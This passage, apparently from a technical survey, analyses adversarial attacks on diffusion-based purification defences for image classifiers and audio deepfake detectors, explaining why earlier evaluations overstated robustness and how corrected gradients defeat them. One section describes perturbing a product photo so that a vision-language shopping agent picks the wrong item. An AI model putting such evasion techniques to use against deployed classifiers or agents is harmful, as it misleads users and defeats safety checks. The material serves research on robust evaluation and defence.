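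Their low-frequency attack builds on UnMarker, Kassis and Hengartner's earlier method for removing image watermarks. It links each pixel's change to those of its neighbours, so the perturbation varies smoothly across the image. An ordinary gradient attack chooses each pixel's change separately, which often produces fine, grainy patterns. The low-frequency attack also puts more of the change in areas where the perceptual distance is less sensitive, and uses exact gradients through the purifier to find changes that mislead the classifier.

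DiffPure removes grainy changes better than smooth ones, and its denoiser is a more likely cause than the noise it adds. Smooth changes mostly move neighbouring pixels together, and in the two-pixel Gaussian example the purifier preserves most of such a change. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise, which they say masks grainy changes but not smooth ones. The noise cannot be the whole explanation, because even an ordinary 8/255 perturbation remains detectable after DiffPure adds noise.

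The table gives DiffPure's accuracy under this attack with majority voting. The vote used 128 runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% |
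| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% |

At most eight of the 256 images survived, so the attack defeats DiffPure within the attack's own budget. But the result doesn't replace the 39.45% or 47.72% measured at 8/255, because the low-frequency attack changed both the shape of the perturbation and the limit on its size. A smooth change in brightness or colour can move many pixels by more than 8/255 without changing LPIPS much. Running the same attack with an additional cap of 8/255 would show how much of its success comes from smoothness alone.

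Kassis and colleagues regard an LPIPS threshold of 0.05 as a guarantee that the changes are imperceptible. They cite earlier work on watermark removal and on perceptual hashing, a technique for recognising copies of images, and print examples of successful attacks. "Guarantee" is too strong, because LPIPS is the output of a neural network and only approximates what people notice. It is also uncertain how well a threshold from other tasks transfers to CIFAR-10's 32×32 pictures, which are already blurry.

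DiffBreak also reran StAdv, the pixel-shifting attack against which DiffPure had originally kept 55.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With exact gradients, StAdv defeated every purifier it was tested on, even under majority voting. It damaged ImageNet images so visibly that the researchers considered it useless there, but the damage was hard to notice on CIFAR-10. Much of DiffPure's apparent protection against this unseen attack therefore came from inaccurate gradients. DiffPure resists unseen attacks better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets than against these two kinds of change.

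Adversarial training did not stop the low-frequency attack either. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, the attack left only 0.78% robust accuracy, or two images out of 256. The attack thus exposes a weakness not only in purification but more broadly in defences that researchers develop and test mainly with norm budgets, and a high rank on RobustBench is no assurance against it. Testing the adversarially trained classifier without DiffPure would show whether the purifier adds any protection against this attack.

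Kassis and colleagues doubt that training a classifier on low-frequency perturbations would help much, because attackers can vary the filters in more ways than training could cover. They suggest that a purifier might instead use random dynamics that attackers cannot access. This would give up part of the white-box assumption, and the designer would have to show that the secrecy does more than hide useful gradients.

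*TARO* (2026) independently confirms the attack's effect on purifiers like DiffPure. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, the low-frequency attack reduced both a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model and a one-step denoiser to 0.0%. Two purifiers that optimise the image, one of them *TARO*'s own new defence, were substantially more robust. That defence also withstood low-frequency images made against the DiffPure variant, but this is a weak test, because DiffPure itself had easily resisted perturbations made without knowledge of it.

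## Guided and redesigned purifiers under attack

DiffPure uses the input image only once, to make the noisy image from which denoising starts. Guided purifiers use it again during denoising and pull each step towards it. This guidance preserves content better, but it also gives the attacker a second way to influence the output.

### How guidance lets a perturbation back in

GDMP, from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), changes each denoising step to

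x_{k−1} = μ_k − s · σ_k² · ∇d(x_k, a_k) + σ_k z_k

Here μ_k is the image the diffusion model would produce on its own, z_k is fresh noise of strength σ_k, and a_k is a noisy copy of the received image. The function d measures the distance between two images, ∇ differentiates it with respect to x_k, and s sets the strength of the guidance. For the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient is 2(x_k − a_k), so each step moves the image a small fraction of the way towards a_k.

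The received image contains the perturbation as well as the content, and the pull restores both. As a simplified example, suppose the denoiser erases 5% of the remaining perturbation at each step. After 100 steps, 0.6% of it is left. Now let guidance also move the image 1% of the way back towards the received image at each step. If r is the surviving share of the perturbation, each step changes it to

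0.95r + 0.01(1 − r)

After 100 steps, r is about 17%. Only 0.2 percentage points of that come through the starting image, and guidance supplies the rest.

An attacker who differentiates only through the starting image therefore misses most of the effect and may also change the image in the wrong direction. Suppose the denoiser erases only 1% per step in a second direction. A change in this direction survives 65 times as well as one in the first if only the starting image is counted, but only about 3.4 times as well if both paths are counted. If the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the first direction, the complete gradient is larger in the first direction, while the incomplete one is larger in the second.

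Guidance also breaks the proofs behind certified purifiers, which require the image to enter only as a single noisy copy.

### GDMP: clean accuracy against robustness

On CIFAR-10, GDMP purifies each image four times in a row, with 36 guided denoising steps each time. In an early test, GDMP had 90.06% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 against an attack that targeted the classifier without the purifier.

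In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim attacked GDMP with PGD and a surrogate that kept all four rounds but used six denoising steps in each. They also compared no guidance with two kinds of guidance: mean squared error (MSE), which compares images pixel by pixel, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust, BPDA | Robust, PGD with surrogate gradients |
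|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| MSE | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The ranking by clean accuracy is the reverse of the ranking under PGD. SSIM guidance gains six points on clean images but loses more than 31 under PGD. The three BPDA results don't show this drop, since they lie within two points of one another. A designer who tuned guidance using clean accuracy and BPDA would have chosen the least robust version.

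The comparison doesn't show whether SSIM is a poor choice of distance or just pulled harder than MSE. Either way, the results fit the simplified example, in which a stronger pull preserves more of both the content and the perturbation.

Kassis and colleagues later attacked the MSE version of GDMP with corrected gradients that include the guidance terms. With a WideResNet-70-16, its robust accuracy was 7.03% in the worst of ten runs and 16.8% under a majority vote of ten. A majority vote of 128 runs raised it to 32.81%, 15 percentage points below DiffPure under the same vote. The low-frequency attack left at most one image in 256 correctly classified.

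It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the guidance terms. Kassis and colleagues credit the guidance gradients for much of the difference between their single-run result of 19.53% and Lee and Kim's surrogate result of 24.06%. But that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and the two attacks used different numbers of steps and purifications.

Their reruns of DiffAttack and DiffHammer are better evidence. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack lowered GDMP's worst-case robustness from 37.7% to 3.91%, a drop of 34 points, compared with 18 points for DiffPure. With DiffHammer, the drops were about 20 points for GDMP and 12.5 for DiffPure. Missing guidance terms would explain GDMP's larger drops, because they affect only GDMP. Running the same attack with and without those terms would settle the question.

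Guidance did not visibly reduce robustness on ImageNet. With the transformer DeiT-S and a budget of 4/255, GDMP and DiffPure both kept about 33% robust accuracy under an eight-run vote. However, GDMP applied SSIM guidance in a single round of 45 steps, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower than DiffPure's (75.0% against 77.34%). The guidance may therefore have been too weak to preserve much of either the content or the perturbation.

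### MimicDiffusion and the missing second derivative

MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide each step. The purified image should then show the same object but contain none of the input's pixels, and therefore none of the perturbation. Its original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, which is higher than DiffPure's clean accuracy.

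In the simplified example, starting from noise makes almost no difference. The surviving share of the perturbation starts at zero instead of 100%, but guidance still raises it to about 17% after 100 steps.

The attack in the original evaluation missed the gradient path through the guidance term to the received image a. The guidance term is already a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to a requires a second derivative, which standard software omits by default. For the squared distance, the guidance term is 2(x − a) and its derivative with respect to a is −2, but the software returns zero.

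In GDMP, the gradient can still flow through the starting image, so even an incomplete gradient contains some useful information. MimicDiffusion has no such path, so if every guidance term is treated as a constant, the whole gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. The measured robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy. An unbounded attack would also have failed, which is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

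Kassis and colleagues switched on second derivatives and ran AutoAttack with 128 purifications per gradient. Robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128, and to 2.73% when a single failure in 128 runs counted against the defense. The majority-vote figure is more informative because worst-case scoring also counts errors that occur without an attack. The drop under majority vote shows that the original result came from missing gradients.

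With the larger WideResNet-70-16, MimicDiffusion scored 27.73% under the same vote, compared with 32.81% for GDMP and 47.72% for DiffPure. DiffPure, which is unguided, is clearly ahead. The five-point gap between the two guided purifiers is within sampling error, so there is no firm evidence that relying entirely on guidance is worse than relying on it partly.

### NADD: guidance towards a shifted copy

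Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, blame GDMP's weakness on pulling the result too close to the attacked image. Their purifier, the Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence, adds much more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the result towards a randomly shifted copy of the received image. Each corrected step amounts to a weighted average:

new image = (1 − w) · (denoiser's result) + w · (x_a + u)

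The shift u has a random direction and a random length between two limits, so the target lies in a ring around the received image x_a. The weight w shrinks as the noise level falls and is zero for the last part of the run. The purifier also adds new noise during denoising.

The shift cannot hide a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a full perturbation of 8/255 has a length of 1.74, while a random shift of length R extends only about R/55 along any one direction. To match the perturbation in its own direction, the shift would have to be about 96 long, but even an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are only 55 apart. The target therefore keeps the perturbation almost intact. If this design resists attacks better than GDMP, it is more likely because of the heavier noise and the unguided final steps, which give the denoiser a chance to remove what guidance brought in.

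Nguyen and colleagues prove that the correction can keep the image within the ring when it stops. Their lower limit is very weak, because with 38 steps it guarantees only a 0.5% chance that the image lies outside the inner edge, and it applies only if that edge is less than about 0.005 from the original. Neither half of the theorem deals with labels.

The design is fairly easy to attack properly. Its guidance is plain arithmetic, so ordinary backpropagation through both paths needs no second derivative. Denoising takes fewer than 38 steps, few enough for an evaluator to compute full gradients. Nguyen and colleagues use PGD with 20 purifications per gradient, running 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. This evaluation avoids the faults that made MimicDiffusion look robust.

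The main result, 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, is reported as 2.07 points above the previous best. But it was measured with AutoAttack, which tends to overestimate the robustness of randomized purifiers. The earlier record appears to be the 42.15% of Lee and Kim's own purifier, measured with PGD. On CIFAR-10, that purifier scored 70.47% under AutoAttack and 55.82% under PGD, so a two-point lead means little if the two defences faced different attacks.

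The 20-step PGD attack on ImageNet is also short. A longer and better averaged attack had lowered the robustness of Liu and colleagues' own ImageNet purifier by almost 12 points, and only such an attack can show whether NADD's robustness would fall by a similar amount. Running one is practical because NADD purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure.

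### Purifying by restoring relations between patches

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different kind of generative model, a masked autoencoder, which cuts an image into patches, hides some and reconstructs them from the rest. Its attention matrix records how much each visible patch contributes to each reconstruction. On a clean image, the model mostly uses similar patches. On an image attacked with AutoAttack, it gives high weight to distant and dissimilar patches, and the reconstruction is visibly worse.

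The purifier adjusts the incoming image to undo this change in attention. The clean attention matrix is unknown at test time, but Dou and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the change to reconstruction error, which can be measured. Up to constants, the reconstruction error on attacked images is at least half the error on clean images plus a multiple of the squared change in attention, so a low error limits how much attention can have changed. They build one version on a masked autoencoder and another on MaskDiT, a masked diffusion model. They also fine-tune both with a classification loss, and report the best results to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet under adaptive attacks.

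The theorem doesn't imply that an image with a low reconstruction error has the right label. An attacker who knows the defence can look for a perturbation that changes the label but keeps the patches consistent with one another. Whether such perturbations exist within the usual budgets has to be tested empirically, and the result depends on how well the attack differentiates the purifier.

If AMRM-Pure follows the gradient of its reconstruction error, the attacker again needs second derivatives. These were zero almost everywhere in the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues, but attention is smooth, so an attack on AMRM-Pure should be able to obtain useful ones. The evaluator has to enable their computation, as with MimicDiffusion. If the attack uses AutoAttack and the purifier draws its masks at random, the evaluator should also test each candidate image several times before counting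 it as a success.

Purifiers that optimise the image have had mixed results. Likelihood maximisation kept only 16.15% average robustness under DiffHammer, but the two optimising purifiers tested in *TARO* withstood the low-frequency attack much better than DiffPure-style ones did. It would be useful to test AMRM-Pure against smooth perturbations, which change neighbouring patches together and so might disturb the relations between them less.

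### An audio purifier with a gate

Purification has also been used beyond images to defend audio deepfake detectors, which try to tell synthetic speech from real recordings. An attacker can add a faint perturbation to a fake so that it passes as real, but heavy purification may erase the subtle artefacts that reveal the fake. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify strongly only when they suspect an attack.

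Their system, DGAP, first purifies the recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. Light purification changes an adversarial recording's score much more than an ordinary one's. If the change is below a threshold set on ordinary recordings, DGAP passes the original through unchanged. Otherwise, it purifies the recording more strongly and the detector classifies the result.

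Kayhan and Yan test three detectors against three white-box attacks and compare DGAP with nine other defences. They report that DGAP gives the best overall protection for every detector and has almost no effect on ordinary recordings. The white-box attacker in the main tests knows the detector but not the purifier. Robustness against such an attacker is weak evidence of robustness against an informed one, as with GDMP's 90.06%. Kayhan and Yan also run a separate attack that takes the defence into account and report that DGAP remains effective.

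The gate changes what an informed attacker should aim for. Write s for the detector's score for real speech and P for the light purification. The attacker wants s(v) to be high while

|s(v) − s(P(v))|

stays below the threshold. A recording that meets both conditions never reaches the strong purifier. So the attacker only needs a perturbation that mostly survives the light one, and DGAP may be little stronger against such an attacker than its weakest setting. An attack that simply backpropagates through the strong branch would miss this weakness. The gate also switches abruptly, so its own gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack needs a separate loss for the score shift.

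DGAP converts the recording to a spectrogram, purifies only the magnitudes and rebuilds the sound with the original phase. An attacker can therefore also bypass the purifier by hiding part of a perturbation in the phase. How much this helps the attacker depends on how strongly the detector responds to phase.

The result also depends on how the defence-aware attack computes its gradients. BPDA would be a weak choice for the purifier because it overestimated GDMP's robustness by about 50 points. Nobody has shown that audio purifiers behave the same way, but using exact gradients through both branches would remove the doubt.

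### Web pages read by agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies purifiers placed in front of an agent that reads web pages as images. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, to choose a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker perturbs the photo of a wrong product so that the agent picks it. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The change is visible, but two annotators recognised the products as well as before.

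Most of the tests assume an attacker who knows the agent's model but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues also run an adaptive attack through the purifier on 60 pages. The attack takes 60 steps, averages the gradient over two noise draws at each step, and tries both ordinary and low-frequency perturbations. The accuracies below were measured with fresh noise.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Adaptive attack |
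|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One noise level everywhere (t* = 0.2) | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DC-4 is a four-step version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, which adds more noise where the model's attention is highest. DC-4+ also raises the noise level in the rest of the image. SSNI estimates a suitable amount of noise for each image, and DiffCAP sets the amount with a stopping rule.

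DC-4 loses 30 points under the adaptive attack but still does far better than JPEG compression or added noise. The protocol is careful in that it separates scoring from the attack, includes smooth perturbations, and checks for convergence and misleading gradients. Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds.

Each attack uses two noise draws per step, fewer than is usual in the CIFAR-10 evaluations. It computes its gradients from 120 purifications, compared with 4,000 in Lee and Kim's PGD attack. With two draws instead of 20, the random error in each gradient is about three times as large. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for DC-4's 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%.

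This matters most for DC-4+. The two versions of the purifier are almost equal against the unaware attacker, but DC-4+ is 23 points ahead under the adaptive attack. The extra noise may really remove more of the perturbation. Lee and Kim also found that more noise helped up to a certain level, though by only about six points with the stochastic sampler. The noise may also make a gradient estimated from two draws too unreliable for the attack to follow, which would overstate the purifier's robustness, much as weak attacks once overstated the benefit of DiffPure's random denoising. Repeating the attack on DC-4+ with 20 draws per step would help separate these explanations.

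Lin and colleagues also tested purifiers that adapt to the input, including SSNI. On shop pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a single fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. Low-frequency perturbations raised SSNI's estimate by only about 1% on the attacked photo, so SSNI added too little noise. DGAP uses the detector's own score instead and may react better, but it would still be sensible to test its gate with low-frequency perturbations.

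The adaptive attacker in this study optimises the perturbation on the exact page the agent will see. A real seller controls one photo and may not know which products will appear beside it, so the practical risk could be lower than 57.5% suggests, even if a stronger attack would lower the white-box figure. Lin and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on the original 200-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, so its robustness to an informed attacker remains unmeasured. That version takes about 46 seconds per purification, compared with one second for DC-4.

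## Where the remaining robustness comes from

Diffusion purifiers still give a classifier some protection after evaluators have corrected the gradients and the scoring. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, strong attacks leave DiffPure with roughly 40% to 50% robust accuracy when evaluators score single runs or votes. The classifier that Liu and colleagues trained scores 0.00% without a purifier. Nie and colleagues attributed the protection to purification returning images to the natural distribution. Later researchers attribute it to the purifier's randomness, or to its tendency to shrink the differences between similar images.

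### Telling the attacker the noise

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of randomness from that of denoising by giving the attacker the exact noise the defence would use on the image, which makes the purifier a deterministic function. They tested a DDPM-based, DiffPure-style purifier with 100 denoising steps on 1,024 images.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
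| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing the initial noise hardly helps an attacker as long as the denoising stays random, but an attacker who knows all the noise removes almost two thirds of the robustness. With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise is the only randomness, and that version lost nearly all its robustness in the same test.

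Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows that the noise will be one of 128 sets. A gradient step averaged over all 128 sets raised the loss much less than a step fitted to one known set. They conclude that randomness gives real protection and that no single direction works for every draw. But they tested this attack on 128 images, and it only extended one gradient step in a straight line. An attack that corrected its direction as it went could do better.

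### Does unknown noise really protect?

Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* but interpret the result differently. When they used the same random seeds in the attack and the evaluation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients, which they say EOT cannot remove.

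The 48-point gap is inflated because the attack without fixed seeds was weak. The 71.9% comes from PGD without averaging, and averaging over 15 runs lowered it to 59.3%. Even then, the perturbations had an average length of only 1.19, compared with 1.74 for one that uses the whole budget and 1.00 for random noise within it. The random gradients probably kept reversing earlier changes, and each of the 40 steps was small. Liu and colleagues attacked a nearly identical purifier with 200 steps and 20 purifications per gradient, which left 41.02% robust accuracy. From 41.02%, the gap is 17 points to Liu and Wei's fixed-noise result and 24 points to Liu and colleagues' own.

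Part of this smaller gap may have nothing to do with bad gradients. Let A(δ, ξ) be 1 if the defence labels an image correctly with perturbation δ and noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

E_ξ[ min_δ A(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min_δ E_ξ[ A(δ, ξ) ]

On the left, the attacker sees the noise before choosing a perturbation, while on the right the attacker has to choose first. Suppose that brightening a patch fools the classifier under half of the noise draws, and darkening it does so under the other half. An attacker who knows the noise always succeeds, but one who doesn't succeeds half the time, however good the gradients are. The randomness therefore protects against a single attempt, although an attacker who can resubmit the image will soon succeed.

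Liu and Wei's measurements suggest that purifiers behave a little like this example. Perturbations fitted to two different noise draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. As a rough model, suppose that each perturbation consists of a part common to all draws and a part specific to one. Averaging over unlimited runs would then give a direction with a correlation of √0.08, or about 0.29, to the best perturbation for any particular draw. With 15 runs, the measured correlation was 0.17. More averaging should therefore strengthen an attack somewhat, but would not make it as strong as an attack computed with the noise known.

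Liu and Wei interpret these correlations with a simple geometric model, in which a perturbation succeeds once it points closely enough towards the best adversarial direction. Under this model, attacks should do better as their correlation with that direction rises. The measurements are consistent with this, but they include no attack with a correlation between 0.2 and 1.

If a defender fixes the noise to stop repeated submissions and the attacker learns that noise, the purifier's robust accuracy drops to about 17% to 24%.

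### Training the denoiser to remove perturbations

Liu and colleagues take the 16.80% as evidence that the denoiser itself is bad at removing adversarial perturbations. Their remedy, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), fine-tunes the diffusion model in two alternating steps:

1. Add noise and a perturbation to a training image, estimate the clean image in one denoising step, and adjust the perturbation to increase a classifier's loss on that estimate. Repeat this five times.
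2. Train the diffusion model to recover the original image from the result.

Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, which adversarial perturbations do not resemble. ADDT therefore draws a set of Gaussian random numbers and gives the largest to the pixel value with the largest perturbation, the second largest to the next, and so on. If ε_δ is the result and ε is ordinary noise, the training input is

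√α · x + √(1 − α) · ( √(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · ε_δ )

where λ, at most 0.3, sets the adversarial share. Without this conversion, the fine-tuned model generated much worse images.

Under the 200-step attack, ADDT raised the DDPM purifier's robust accuracy from 41.02% to 46.19% and DiffPure's from 48.93% to 55.76%, with little change in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone had no effect in a shorter test. ADDT also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, so at least part of the gain comes from better denoising. These gains are similar to the 5.5 points from the retrained purifier in *ADBM*, but on ImageNet ADDT gained only half a point.

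Liu and colleagues also added more randomness to DiffPure's denoising. Robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, and clean accuracy fell by four points. The attack used only 20 steps and ten purifications per gradient, so noisier gradients may account for some of the rise.

### Purified images move away from the originals

Nie and colleagues describe purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei tested this by measuring the Euclidean distance to the clean image before and after purification. On CIFAR-10, the distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64 with a DDPM and to 2.81 with a deterministic sampler. Structural similarity also fell, and distances on ImageNet grew about fivefold.

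The same happened when they replaced the attack with random noise of the same size, so most of the movement comes from the purifier. Purification brought images slightly closer to the originals only when the noise was four times as large. The classifier still labelled about 86% of purified clean images correctly, even though purification had moved them three times as far as an adversarial perturbation would. The direction of a change evidently affects the classifier's output more than its length does.

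This rules out literal restoration, but purified images could still return to the natural distribution, because even a perfect purifier would move clean images. Many natural images could have produced a given noisy one, and an ideal random purifier picks one of them according to its probability given the noisy image. The original follows the same distribution, so the expected squared distance between the two is twice the variance of that distribution.

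Liu and Wei's second test is more relevant. It used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a neural network. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by this measure, but FID did not predict robustness. When a purifier that skips the initial noise denoised for 150 steps instead of 20, its FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while its fixed-noise robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. FID ignores labels and only roughly measures the distance between distributions, but the result is still evidence against using that distance to explain a purifier's robustness.

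### Measuring compression

Liu and Wei found a better predictor by keeping the noise fixed and purifying many slightly different versions of an image. The results lay close together, with random changes shrinking from an average length of 1.00 to 0.24. When the noise varied instead, the results lay an average of 3.28 from their centre.

They define the compression rate of a purifier f with fixed noise ξ as

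‖f_ξ(x + η) − f_ξ(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small change to the image x. A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the change survives. They average the rate over random changes, so measuring it takes no gradients. The table gives this average, followed by robust accuracy under PGD with the noise fixed.

| Purifier | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552 / 0.1% | 0.299 / 8.6% | 0.231 / 23.7% | 0.201 / 35.3% |
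| DDPM without initial noise | 0.461 / 0.6% | 0.248 / 18.5% | 0.195 / 34.9% | 0.177 / 43.0% |
| Deterministic sampler | 0.641 / 0.1% | 0.364 / 2.2% | 0.281 / 10.9% | 0.241 / 15.6% |

Robust accuracy rises as the compression rate falls, and all three purifiers follow roughly the same curve. Liu and Wei attribute the curve to the classifier's own tolerance of small changes. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 affects the classifier like one of about 1.8/255. They measured how many purified clean images the bare classifier would still get right under an attack of the reduced size. For 100 steps, this predicts robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, close to the measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

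The compression comes almost entirely from denoising, since the forward process multiplies a change by √α, or about 0.95. Liu and Wei show that a denoising step multiplies a random change by approximately

(1 + (b/d) · ∇·s) / √(1 − b)

Here b is the noise variance the forward process adds in the corresponding step, d is the number of pixel values and ∇·s is the divergence of the score. When the divergence is sufficiently negative, the score pulls neighbouring images together. The Gaussian example used earlier for gradients works the same way.

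The rate can overstate robustness because it averages over random changes, while an attacker looks for the changes that survive best. This is probably why DiffBreak's low-frequency attack succeeds, and it may also explain why two of the three predictions are too high. The ImageNet prediction looks worse, because Liu and Wei predict 42.2% accuracy for a DDPM purifier under attack and leave the test to future work, but their fixed-noise attack on a DDPM purifier had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%. That attack used BPDA, so the true figure is probably lower. The two experiments report different clean accuracies, so their settings may not match exactly.

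### Mapping the purifier's response

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, looked at individual pixels. (This is a different group from the one behind DiffHammer.) They purified an image ten times and averaged the results to get a baseline. They then raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 16/255, purified the altered image ten times, and compared the average with the baseline. After five such patterns, they gave each pixel value one of three labels:

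- *purified*, if the output stayed within 2/255 of the baseline every time;
- *smooth*, if it always moved further than that in the same direction, although the patterns had pushed the input both ways;
- *sensitive* in all other cases.

Their maps show more smooth areas than purified ones. They conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it. This agrees with Liu and Wei's distances, but random error could produce the same pattern. Liu and Wei found that purification moves a typical pixel value by roughly 10/255 on ImageNet, and that most of the movement on CIFAR-10 was random. If that also holds here, averaging ten runs leaves an error of about 3/255, which is more than the threshold. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so an error in it shifts all five in the same direction. With Gaussian errors of about 3/255, a pixel whose perturbation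 the purifier had removed completely would be classified as smooth about 12% of the time and as purified about 1% of the time. Using the same noise for the baseline and the altered images would avoid this problem.

Wang and colleagues also use response maps to explain why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the identity function is a fair substitute for them, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images in structured ways. In the paper's attacks at 4/255, BPDA succeeded on 81.8% of images protected by a noise-and-blur filter and only 15.8% of those protected by DiffPure. But it succeeded more often against SSNI, also a diffusion purifier, than against JPEG compression (64.0% compared with 54.2%). SSNI may alter images less, since it had the highest clean accuracy of the purifiers tested.

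BPDA gives an inaccurate gradient when the purifier shrinks some changes to its input much more than others, so this uneven compression explains the error more directly than how much the purifier alters the image. A purifier that added the same fixed pattern to every image could alter images a great deal, and BPDA's gradient would still be exact.

The study's own attack computes gradients through a three-step deterministic denoiser, and the study then tests the resulting images on other purifiers. The attack succeeded on 63.6% of images against DiffPure, even though DiffPure used a different sampler and fresh noise. Some perturbations therefore work without being fitted to a particular purifier or noise draw.

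### Comparing the explanations

| Observation | Return to the natural distribution | Randomness | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise raises robust accuracy, up to a point | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Purified images are farther from the originals | Fits, unless it means exact restoration | Fits | Fits |
| Robust accuracy falls sharply when the attacker knows the noise | Does not explain it | Fits | Does not explain it |
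| Some robustness survives known noise | Fits | Does not explain it | Fits |
| FID does not track robustness | Counts against it | Neutral | Neutral |
| Skipping the initial noise raises fixed-noise robustness | Counts against noise washing out the attack | Does not explain it | Fits |

DiffBreak's theorem does not help to choose between them, because it applies to any smooth random step before a classifier.

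Compression and the return to the natural distribution are compatible explanations. In the Gaussian example, the pull towards likely images shrinks a perturbation, most strongly in directions where natural images hardly vary. The compression account adds a measurement that tracks robustness on CIFAR-10, whereas the distance between distributions does not track it. Neither account explains the effect of knowing the noise, so randomness must make a separate contribution to robustness.

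How much unpredictable noise contributes to robustness depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With unlimited attempts, an attacker can keep trying until a noise draw suits the perturbation, so under ideal attacks robustness cannot exceed the known-noise figure. Kassis and colleagues found that about 17% of images withstood their attack on DiffPure through thousands of purifications, and Liu and colleagues measured 16.80% robustness when the attacker knew the noise. These figures may be close by coincidence, since the purifiers and classifiers differ, but both tests remove most of the benefit of unpredictable noise.

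## What diffusion denoised smoothing guarantees and purification does not

Attacks on DiffPure can only give upper bounds on its robust accuracy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presented diffusion denoised smoothing, a defence that uses almost the same parts as DiffPure but has a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 63.0% against all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5.

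### Noise, denoise, classify, vote

The defence processes an image in five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Find the diffusion time at which the forward process has the same ratio of noise to image, by solving σ² = (1 − α)/α, and multiply the noisy image by √α.
3. Run the diffusion network once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with fresh noise many times and return the most common label.

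Voting over noisy copies is an older technique called randomized smoothing. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so earlier versions needed a specially trained classifier or denoiser. A diffusion model can already denoise at every noise level, and it does so better than a network trained for a single level. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5 by Carlini and colleagues, a classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly when the denoiser was trained on the full range of noise levels, and 60.1% when it was trained only on that level. They write that their method requires no new technical ideas.

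Step 3 calls the network once, while DiffPure calls it 100 times. Carlini and colleagues found that a full random denoising run gives sharper images but adds details that were not in the original, which can mislead the classifier. They attribute this to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys information about the image. A deterministic sampler with 35 network calls avoids that noise, and at σ = 0.5 it raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%.

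### The certified radius

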